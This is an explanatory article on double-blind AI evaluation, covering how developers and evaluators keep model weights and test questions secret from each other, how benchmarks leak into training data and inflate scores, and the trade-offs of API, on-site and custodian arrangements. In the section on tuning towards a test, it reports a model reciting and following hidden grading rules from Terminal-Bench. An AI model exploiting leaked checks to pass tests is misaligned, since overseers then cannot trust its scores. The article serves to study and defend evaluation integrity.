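# Two-sided secrecy in AI model evaluation: keeping the tests and the model weights hidden at once

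## What each side hides, and why both secrets matter

In a double-blind evaluation of an AI model, the company that built the model cannot see the test questions, and the outside body that runs the test cannot see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Governments and companies rely on outside tests to find out what a model can do, including what harm it could help someone do. But the company and the tester each own something they have good reason not to show.

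Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 unpublished questions and wants to know how many of them a developer's unreleased model gets right. To run the test, someone has to put the questions and the model on the same computer. If the computer belongs to the developer, the developer can read the questions, store them and train later models on them. If it belongs to the evaluator, the evaluator can copy the model, and so can anyone who breaks into the evaluator's network. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this from the developer's side, at Google, as a choice between handing over the prompts and handing over the weights. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for such tests, gives much the same account in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

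The dilemma arises only with proprietary models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, the evaluator can download them and run the test on their own computers.

### Weights, access and hashes

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text. A separate, much smaller program, the inference code, loads the weights and computes each answer. Anyone who copies the weights and has the code to run them has the model. The evaluator's file is the test set, which contains questions and usually their answers or rules for marking.

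Most outside evaluators use a model through an application programming interface (API), sending questions over the internet to the developer's servers and receiving the model's answers. The weights stay secret because they remain on those servers, but the developer can read the test questions, which arrive in plain text.

Access can also go beyond questions and answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see and alter everything that happens inside the model during a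 calculation.

Deeper access can make an evaluation more precise. Suppose a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7. An evaluator with grey-box access can read that number directly, while one who sees only text must ask the question repeatedly and count the correct answers, and after a hundred tries can estimate the probability only to within about nine percentage points either way. But an outsider who collects enough of these probabilities can work out details of the model's size and internal structure. White-box methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses, but Charnock and colleagues rate white-box access as the largest security risk of the three levels of access.

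Another tool that recurs throughout the subject is the hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters whether the file is a single sentence or a terabyte of weights. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

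This allows a hash commitment. Before the test, the evaluator publishes the fingerprint of its 1,000 questions, which doesn't reveal the questions. If it later opens the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint to check whether anyone swapped a question after seeing the model's answers. If the text is short enough to guess, the evaluator adds random characters before hashing it, since an outsider could otherwise hash likely guesses and compare. A developer can commit to its weights too, but the commitment only fixes the file and is no evidence that those weights produced the answers.

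### The mutual privacy problem

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the dilemma. The developer, M ("model owner" in the paper), knows a set of things, I_M, and the evaluator, E, knows a set, I_E. The two sets may overlap. Each party wants to keep part of its own set private from the other, and these private sets are P_M and P_E. Each also has a required set, the things it may demand from the other for the evaluation to go ahead. The evaluator's required set, R_E, therefore lies within I_M, and the developer's, R_M, lies within I_E.

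A privacy problem exists if either of these holds:

- P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅: the evaluator requires something that the developer wants to hide.
- P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅: the developer requires something that the evaluator wants to hide.

If both conditions hold at once, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. (The paper's verbal explanation of the first condition swaps the two parties; the reading above follows the symbols.) "Information" here includes facts and procedures, access to things such as a model or a dataset, and assurances, for instance that a secret has stayed secret.

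In the opening case, P_M contains the weights and P_E contains the 1,000 questions. The evaluator wants the weights because running the model itself is the surest way to know that nobody else recorded the questions; a question-and-answer test otherwise needs only the answers. The developer needs assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and guards whatever it receives. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch, which reveals the questions. Bucknall and colleagues concede that the developer doesn't strictly need to read them. Each party's required set therefore overlaps with what the other hides, though neither wants the other's secret for its own sake.

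If some arrangement could supply the two assurances without revealing the tests or the weights, each side would need less of what the other hides, and in the simplest case none of it. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer, are one attempt at this. Tests that examine a model's internals are harder to accommodate, because the evaluator needs part of what the developer hides.

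Bucknall and colleagues list a good deal more than weights and questions. The table arranges the main items by owner.

| Item | Owner | Why the owner hides it | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and other internals | Developer | Expensive to produce; open to theft and misuse | More powerful tests, such as an automated search for inputs that defeat the safeguards |
| Architecture, training and sampling methods | Developer | Competitors could copy them | To explain why the model behaved as it did |
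| Training data | Developer | Cost, personal data, possible copyright claims | To see whether the model has met similar questions before |
| Exact model version | Developer | Could reveal design details; vagueness leaves room to swap versions | To know whether users get the model that took the test |
| Version without safeguards | Developer | Could produce harmful output and damage its reputation | To measure the upper limit of what the model can do |
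| Questions and answers | Evaluator | Keeps the score valid; some content is dangerous | To check that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits |
| Methods and metrics | Evaluator | The developer could tune the model to them | To supervise the test, or to help the evaluator run it well |

Some of these conflicts look easier to settle than others. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, as an early step, that developers give every model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Training data is among the most contentious items because developers' objections are commercial, legal and ethical.

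### Why evaluators hide the test

The first reason to hide the tests is that a model that has seen them can score higher than it should. Isaac and colleagues compare it to a student who has seen the exam paper and may get full marks without knowing the subject. Evaluators call the problem contamination, meaning that test items, or close variants of them, were in the data on which a developer trained or tuned the model. The next section covers how far contamination raises scores, but evaluators already act on the risk. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise outside evaluators that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk. The US standards agency NIST has a programme that tests models on unseen datasets in a sequestered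 environment to keep the data out of training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

Worry about leaks through APIs has also changed which tests evaluators are willing to run. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, includes one fully private collection and another that is "semi-private". Evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 model on the semi-private collection rather than the fully private one because they assumed that anything sent through a commercial API might leak.

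Hiding the questions may not be enough if the developer knows how the evaluator will score the answers. For example, a test of a filter for harmful messages might count only the share of harmful messages caught. A filter that blocks every message would score 100% but be useless. Bucknall and colleagues draw a parallel with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had run. The cars' emission controls worked properly during the test but underperformed on the road. Bucknall and colleagues reasonably suppose that Volkswagen needed detailed knowledge of the test procedure to write that software. An AI developer would not need such software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

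The second reason is that some questions are dangerous to publish. A good question about a pathogen can show which step of a procedure specialists consider difficult, and its marking scheme may contain the solution. The same goes for questions about breaking into computer networks. This danger requires stricter secrecy than the first reason does. Keeping a score valid only requires keeping the questions out of the developer's training and tuning. Dangerous material has to be kept from everyone who doesn't need to see it, and it can also leak from a developer's server logs, even if the developer keeps a promise never to train on it.

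Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add a commercial motive for keeping tests secret. If auditors could keep their prompts secret, the prompts would be intellectual property, and auditing could more easily support private businesses.

### Why developers hide the model

Training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Bucknall and colleagues, and a thief who takes the finished weights pays none of it. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, warns that a thief can also run the weights without the safeguards that surround the public model. These include filters on questions and answers, monitoring for abuse and limits on use, and most of them are separate from the weights. Governments therefore treat the security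 of weights as a matter of national security as well as trade.

Architecture, the model's internal layout, matters for a different reason. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns the design gets some of that saving without doing the research. OpenAI gave competition as a reason for leaving architectural details out of its GPT-4 technical report.

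Inference code can be just as revealing. Developers now get better answers from a model by using more computation on each question, and their methods for doing so are trade secrets that may appear in the code rather than in the weights. This complicates any joint test, because the developer has commercial reasons to keep the code hidden, but an evaluator that can't read the code can't tell whether it copies the test questions.

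### Unequal losses

Leaking the questions and leaking the weights would do different amounts of harm. If the 1,000 questions leak, the evaluator has to retire them and pay for new ones, which take skilled labour to produce. Scale AI's chemistry test DualChem, covered in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, has 600 questions that experts curated and doctoral-level reviewers checked. An evaluator can prepare for a leak by keeping a reserve set of questions that it has never run on any model, as the consortium MLCommons does for its AILuminate safety test. Even then, scores on the new questions may not be comparable with scores on the old ones, and because a leak can go unnoticed for months, the evaluator may not know which earlier results to discard.

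A developer whose weights are stolen has no equivalent remedy. It can train a newer model, which may make the stolen one less valuable commercially, but it cannot recall the copy, update it or cut off its users. Anyone who holds the file can keep using every capability the model had when it was stolen.

This difference largely explains current practice. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading developer's unprotected weights in order to keep a test secret. Some evaluators do get direct access to weights for other high-stakes work, such as examining a model's internal calculations, but they tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees.

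Tests with dangerous content are the exception to this comparison. If a question about a pathogen leaks, the evaluator can write a new one, but people who read the old one will still have the information. The evaluator's loss may then be as permanent as the developer's, and an arrangement that treats leaked questions as less serious than leaked weights would underestimate the risk.

### Who can walk away

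Outside evaluations mostly take place by voluntary agreement, so a developer loses little by refusing an evaluator deeper access or proof that nobody is logging its questions. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that developers' secrets are strictly protected, while evaluators often get the bare minimum of access and no solid guarantee of privacy. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which surveys current practice, finds that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that most get only the access that ordinary users have. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The code also requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access to the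 model, but it leaves that word largely undefined.

The US government's framework for testing leading models is also voluntary. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a critical opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire from August 2026, cites an Axios report that the White House would not publish the updated version, so outsiders would not learn which companies it covers or what criteria it uses to judge them.

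Evaluators have some leverage. A developer that wants a convincing endorsement needs a test that nobody can accuse it of having seen, and an evaluator can hold back its best questions until the terms improve, as the makers of ARC-AGI did. This works only on developers who want the endorsement. For the others, Beers and Toner look to legislation that would require companies to accept important research they would rather refuse. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted duty to submit to outside tests could reverse the imbalance and leave the weights poorly protected.

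## How tests leak and what a leak does to a score

A leak raises a model's score by an amount that depends on how many questions leaked and how much better the model does on them than it otherwise would. Let a be the share of questions the model can answer without having seen them, c the share of the test that leaked, and m the share of leaked questions it gets right. The observed score is then

(1 − c)a + cm = a + c(m − a).

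Suppose a model can answer 60% of the evaluator's 1,000 questions without having seen them, but 100 of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score is 60 + 0.1 × (100 − 60) = 64%. Chance typically moves such a score by about 1.5 points (the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000)), so most readers would take the extra four points for real ability. A competing model with a true accuracy of 62% and no leak would come second when it should have come first.

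The evaluator sees only the 64%, which an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 64% would also get. The same leak raises a stronger model's score less, adding one point at a true accuracy of 90%. The formula also assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest and that seeing them doesn't help the model answer the others. Experiments with paraphrased questions, described below, cast doubt on the last assumption.

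### How many copies it takes

The value of m depends on how well the model has memorised what leaked. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured this by training language models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights. They mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training text. They trained a separate model for each combination they tried, and the models had to write out solutions instead of choosing from a list.

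With up to 10 copies of the test in their training data, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores rose to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gains came entirely from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero at every model size they checked.

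Another measure moved much sooner. A model's loss on a text is low when the model gives high probability to each next word. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where L is the loss on the MATH solutions, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ and α set how fast the loss falls as C grows. E is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer spent. A single copy of the test brought almost all the models below the E estimated for clean training data, and with 316 copies E itself fell from 3.594 to 0.0347. So one copy leaves a trace in the model's probabilities, even though models this small need many more before they can write out a whole solution.

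Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Making the model's word choices more random also disrupted the memorised solutions, cutting some scores by a factor of 40. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that their thresholds may not hold for much larger models. A hundred copies of the test come to about 140 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 2% of their largest model's training text. They would be a far smaller share of the training data for a commercial model, which is also far better at memorising.

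### Copies on the open web

Developers gather much of their training text by crawling the web, where many benchmarks are freely available. Some benchmark makers put their files in password-protected folders to keep crawlers out, but Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRUCE* that nobody can guarantee there are no other copies elsewhere.

The clearest recent measurement is in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, by Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026). They examined four downloadable base models, which have been through the first, general stage of training but not later tuning. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer,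 and none of it had appeared in the prompt.

The table shows results for HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), followed by averages over all 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | GSM8K recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
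| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, even reproduced a spelling mistake in one of the HumanEval problems. It drops from first place to last in the final column, but that column exaggerates the leak's effect because it counts every question the model can recite as one it would otherwise have failed. On HumanEval, this capped ERNIE's adjusted score at 3.7%, however good the model was.

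The published GSM8K figures allow a lower estimate of the inflation. ERNIE scored 91.2% overall, which works out to about 92% on the questions it recited and 86% on the others. With 86% as a, the formula gives an inflation of about five points, whereas marking the recited questions wrong lowers the score by 74 points. The five-point estimate is too low if ERNIE had also seen questions that it didn't recite. The experiment also can't show whether the questions entered the training data through a crawl or someone added them deliberately.

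Test questions can also leak by accident into carefully selected training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error.

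### Prompts sent during an evaluation

Evaluators can leak a test by running it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research from roughly the first year of ChatGPT. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 (42%) used ChatGPT's web interface, where the terms allowed OpenAI to train on what people typed. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Rajore and colleagues later cited these figures in their case for private benchmarks.

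The survey measured exposure and provides no evidence that OpenAI trained on any of the samples. The total is rough, since Balloccu and colleagues assumed a paper had used a whole dataset unless it mentioned sampling. OpenAI's policy also excluded from training any data sent through its API, which opened in March 2023 and which most outside evaluators now use. The survey is therefore weak evidence about an evaluator who sends secret questions through an API under contract.

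The damage from a leak is hard to undo. Researchers wrap test questions in instructions, shorten them or alter them on purpose, so a developer who searches its logs for exact copies will miss many. The questions are useful for training even without answers. Balloccu and colleagues cite a study in which tuning a model on text with task instructions improved its results, even though the text contained no correct answers.

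### FrontierMath and its funder

A developer can also get a test by paying for it. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a reserved set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

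Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew none of this. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

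When Epoch AI published its clarification, it was still finishing the reserved set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too, but would receive them without the solutions. Withholding the solutions gives only limited protection, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, replying to a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, wrote that the two organisations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the benchmark. He added that OpenAI employees had publicly called it "strongly held out". Outsiders had to rely on that verbal agreement when judging whether training on the benchmark had inflated the o3 score. FrontierMath has had 338 problems since a round of corrections in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still lists OpenAI as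 a funder with exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

### Tuning towards a test

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for instance by training it on similar questions they have written or on the benchmark's answer format. (They can also submit many variants of a model and publish the best score, which doesn't require seeing the test.) Qin and colleagues call this kind of tuning "benchmaxxing". To look for it, they repeated an experiment that makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The drop is consistent with tuning to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also just be harder.

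Kimi K3.1 Pro also showed signs of having seen parts of a test that should have been secret. Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, scores each attempt with checks that the model isn't supposed to see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't give the range of each voice. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges used in the hidden checks.

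A trained musician could guess conventional vocal ranges, so one match of this kind is weak evidence. The comparison with the model's predecessor is stronger evidence. When the models were solving tasks normally, an automatic judge found hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. Qin and colleagues were replicating an earlier audit by R40 Research, which found that the newer model kept following such rules even after the auditors edited the task to contradict them.

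### Paraphrases and translations

A test can leak through a version with different wording. Rajore and colleagues give the example of XNLI and MLQA, two multilingual benchmarks translated from English. A model that has seen the English original may be able to recover the answer in another language, even if the translation never leaked.

Spiesberger and colleagues studied "semantic duplicates", which are training items worded differently from a test question but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all of Olmo 3's tuning data and a 1% sample of its general training text, and found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds because the exercises are so basic. One asks for a function that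 flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several of those.

They then tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. In a more realistic run, duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data, and accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. They generated the MuSR duplicates themselves because they found none in the data they searched. The result therefore estimates how much such exposure can raise a score, and Olmo 3's published MuSR score may not have been affected.

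Schaeffer and colleagues' models gained nothing on reworded problems, which seems to conflict with this result. But those models were at least 20 times smaller and could barely do mathematics, so they could only rely on memorised text. Spiesberger and colleagues started with a capable model and trained it on worked reasoning.

If gains do spread to unseen questions, a rises and the formula understates the inflation. Reserve sets, a common safeguard, also become less reliable. If the reserve questions are in the same style as the old ones, scores would rise on both, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked.

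### Comparing public and private questions

The most direct way to check for a leak is to compare a model's score on public questions with its score on matching private ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the inflation gap as the first score minus the second. It describes a 2024 study in which researchers wrote a private counterpart to a public question-answering benchmark and used four statistical checks to make sure the two were equivalent. Across 20 models, the largest gap was 16 points, and a typical one would be smaller.

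Other benchmarks show no gap. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, has a public and a private part, and 47 model configurations got almost the same results on both (a correlation of about 0.97). But if the public part was first released with the paper, most of those models could not have been trained on it.

Recent commercial models show signs of exposure. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess a missing answer option. All three succeeded far more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated questions. Predictable patterns in the options can also help with such guesses, and the experiment did not measure how much any score had risen. Because gaps range from nothing to 16 points, an evaluator can't correct for leaks by subtracting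 a fixed amount from every score.

### Why checking afterwards is unreliable

In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well 31 models could predict the exact text of GSM8K and MATH. They compared this with how well the models predicted paraphrased versions, since a model that has memorised the original should do noticeably better on it. About half the models appeared to have trained on the benchmarks' practice questions, which developers are allowed to use. There was less evidence of training on the test questions. Trask and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, which is a stronger claim than the findings support.

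The method can easily miss a leak. The developers of Aquila2 had accidentally trained it on the entire GSM8K test set, yet it did poorly when Xu and colleagues asked it to continue the exact text, because it kept writing "The answer is" where the original has a row of symbols. It had probably learned from a reformatted copy. A model that has seen both the practice and test questions can also look like one that has seen neither, since the method partly relies on the difference between its results on the two sets.

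Commercial models are harder still to check, because their developers rarely let outsiders read the probabilities, and some filter out text that closely matches the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that ten detection methods became weaker or fell to near chance on contaminated reasoning models. Checks can also produce false alarms. All four models that Qin and colleagues tested appeared to recite 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but that test is built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model shown one can easily produce the other.

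Searching the training data itself would avoid some of these problems, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the paraphrased duplicates they identified. Searching for a secret test also requires someone to compare its questions with the training data, so either the developer sees the test or the evaluator sees the data.

When a model recites a long test question that was not in its prompt, that is good evidence of a leak. Failing to recite the question is much weaker evidence that there was no leak, which is what an evaluator needs to establish before publishing a score. Rajore and colleagues conclude that evaluators should concentrate on preventing leaks.

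### Whether promises are enough

Developers can help prevent leaks without special hardware by promising not to log an evaluator's prompts and signing a contract not to train on them. Trask and colleagues, who built a technical alternative, concede that such arrangements have long kept outside test prompts confidential. Developers also have their own reason to comply, since they need clean tests to know whether their models are improving. None of the cases above shows a developer breaking a written promise about a secret test. Contracts are also cheap, and they are probably good enough for routine evaluations between organisations that trust each other.

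Contracts are weaker against accidents. The developers of Aquila2 and Olmo 3 contaminated their models by mistake, and a contract can't stop an engineer from copying the wrong log file into a training set. Contracts are also hard to enforce, because a breach may go undetected. Even a contract that both sides honour does little to convince a third party, such as a government or a competitor, who has to take the developer's word.

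A technical barrier such as a secure enclave could stop a developer from keeping the prompts it receives during a test. It would not have changed the FrontierMath case, because OpenAI owned the problems and was entitled to read them. It also cannot help when questions are already on the web, or when training data happens to contain the same problems in other words.

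## Trusting the developer, the evaluator or a custodian

Without special hardware or cryptography, at least one party has to trust whoever controls the computer that runs the test. The table compares four such arrangements.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who can read the test | Who can copy the weights | What comes out | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator queries the developer's API under a no-logging promise | Questions | Evaluator and developer | Developer | Answers, which the evaluator marks | Later models do unusually well on the test |
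| Developer sends the weights to the evaluator | Weights and inference code | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Any result the evaluator computes | A stolen copy appears online |
| Evaluator works at the developer's site | Questions, which the evaluator brings along | Evaluator, and the developer if it records the session | Developer, and the evaluator if the site's controls fail | Whatever the developer lets the evaluator take away | Security logs show copied files, or later models do unusually well |
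| Custodian receives both | Weights, code, questions and marking rules | Evaluator and custodian | Developer and custodian | Scores in a form agreed beforehand | Either file leaks, and both its owner and the custodian are suspects |

### Promises not to log

An evaluator who uses the developer's API has to reveal the questions to the developer's servers but can withhold the answers and marking rules. A developer that breaks its promise therefore gets only the questions.

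Under "zero data retention" terms, the developer agrees not to store the questions or the model's replies. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers offer these terms to certain customers, but found it unclear whether outside evaluators get them too, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to them.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has organised its tests around this weakness. It publishes some tasks and divides the rest into two secret sets, each with 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. It sends the "semi-private" set to commercial models through their APIs and requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider. It keeps the private set for its competition and lets only a few trusted parties see it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, calls only the private set "theoretically free from leakage".

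ARC Prize uses other safeguards besides the agreements. It turns off web search during tests, since a search could leak a task, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, so models should do better on them. If the gap shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

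This comparison can easily miss a small leak. Suppose a model would solve 60% of the 120 semi-private tasks unaided and has memorised six of them. By the formula in the previous section, its score rises by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, while chance typically moves a score on 120 tasks by about 4.5 points. The gap can also shrink without a leak. ARC Prize's *Results* lists many recent models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap. On ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder than the semi-private ones, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap.

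If ARC Prize believes that someone has targeted its secret tasks, it can publicly withdraw the score and bar the offender from future tests. These penalties matter to a developer that wants the endorsement. But ARC Prize would first need evidence, and the most direct evidence would be on the developer's servers.

This arrangement is attractive mainly because it requires little from either side. The evaluator needs no specialised computers, and ARC Prize caps the cost of each run at $10,000. A developer that can see the test may also be able to improve it. After METR (then called ARC, and unrelated to ARC Prize) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more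 access and information. Evaluators might then have to rediscover things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth this extra work.

### When the developer insists on keeping logs

Developers also have a safety reason to store what users send. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out the terms for the company's most capable models, introduced a 30-day minimum retention period for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with no zero-retention option. Anthropic explained that some kinds of misuse can be detected only across many requests. This is a particular problem for evaluators who test for dangerous abilities, because their questions look like the misuse Anthropic is trying to detect.

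ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under these terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators withheld their secret prompts.

The two sides seem to have reached some arrangement since then. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but gives no score on ARC-AGI-3. For Fable 5.2, which dates from November 2026, it lists scores on all three versions. It doesn't state the retention terms alongside these results, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic made an exception.

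By default, Anthropic still keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days. Eligible customers can get zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications, but the arrangement is temporary, Anthropic may withdraw it, and the terms don't mention evaluators. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the planned replacement, which will let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will scan the logs for misuse, and the customer's staff will review anything suspicious. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack.

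If Anthropic extended this system to evaluators, it would no longer need to store a copy of their questions. But the questions would still pass through its servers in readable form, and its software would still read the logs. Evaluators would need to trust Anthropic less, but they would still depend on its word that it kept no other copy.

### Handing over the weights

Sending the weights to the evaluator prevents the developer from logging the test questions. The evaluator loads the model onto its own machines, disconnects them from the internet and runs the test there. The developer then has to trust the evaluator's staff and network with the weights.

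Contests already work this way. Teams in the 2025 ARC Prize competition submitted their systems to the contest platform Kaggle, where the final test ran without internet access. ARC Prize points out that this excludes systems that rely on the API of a model such as GPT or Claude. The public standings during the contest used the semi-private tasks, while scores on the private tasks decided the winners.

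The arrangement works because contestants don't need to keep their models secret. They had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, and prizewinners had to publish reproducible code or methods. NVIDIA's winning team scored 24% with a model of 4 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. A company with a valuable unreleased model would have no reason to enter on these terms.

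ARC Prize also verifies some outside submissions on its semi-private tasks. Its staff read the submitted code to check that it doesn't log sensitive information or call unknown services, then replace the public tasks with the semi-private ones and run the program for up to 12 hours. They accept the new score only if it is within 10 percentage points of the score on the public tasks for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The semi-private tasks may still leave ARC Prize's control, because many submissions do their heavy computation at an outside cloud company.

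In a well-known case, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to a combination of human and technical errors and inadequate protection. A single evaluator with a guarded room and disconnected machines would be a smaller risk than the group of researchers who received LLaMA.

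### Testing at the developer's site

The evaluator can send staff to the developer's offices to test the model there, so that the weights stay in the building. The staff bring the questions with them and use a machine on site, perhaps with permission to inspect the model's internals. They can do more than an API allows.

The test is less safe than the weights when the model stays on the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues object that earlier proposals for deeper access all keep it there, which lets the developer observe the questions. The developer can still observe them when evaluators bring them in person, if the machine that reads them belongs to the developer.

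Standard security advice can make this worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review each session to prevent theft of the model, and that developers review query patterns to stop an outsider from reconstructing how they built it. These precautions are reasonable when only the model is secret, but in a double-blind evaluation a complete log would contain the test. The parties could instead record only how much data leaves the machine and when, or seal the full log and open it only in a dispute.

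Another option is for the evaluator to bring its own computer. The developer loads the weights onto it, and the computer stays on site until both sides have watched its disks being wiped or destroyed. The evaluator then has more reason to believe that nothing is recording the questions, and the developer knows that the computer didn't leave with the weights on its disks. Both sides would still want to inspect the hardware for hidden storage or transmitters. Large models also need more computing power than an evaluator can easily bring to the site.

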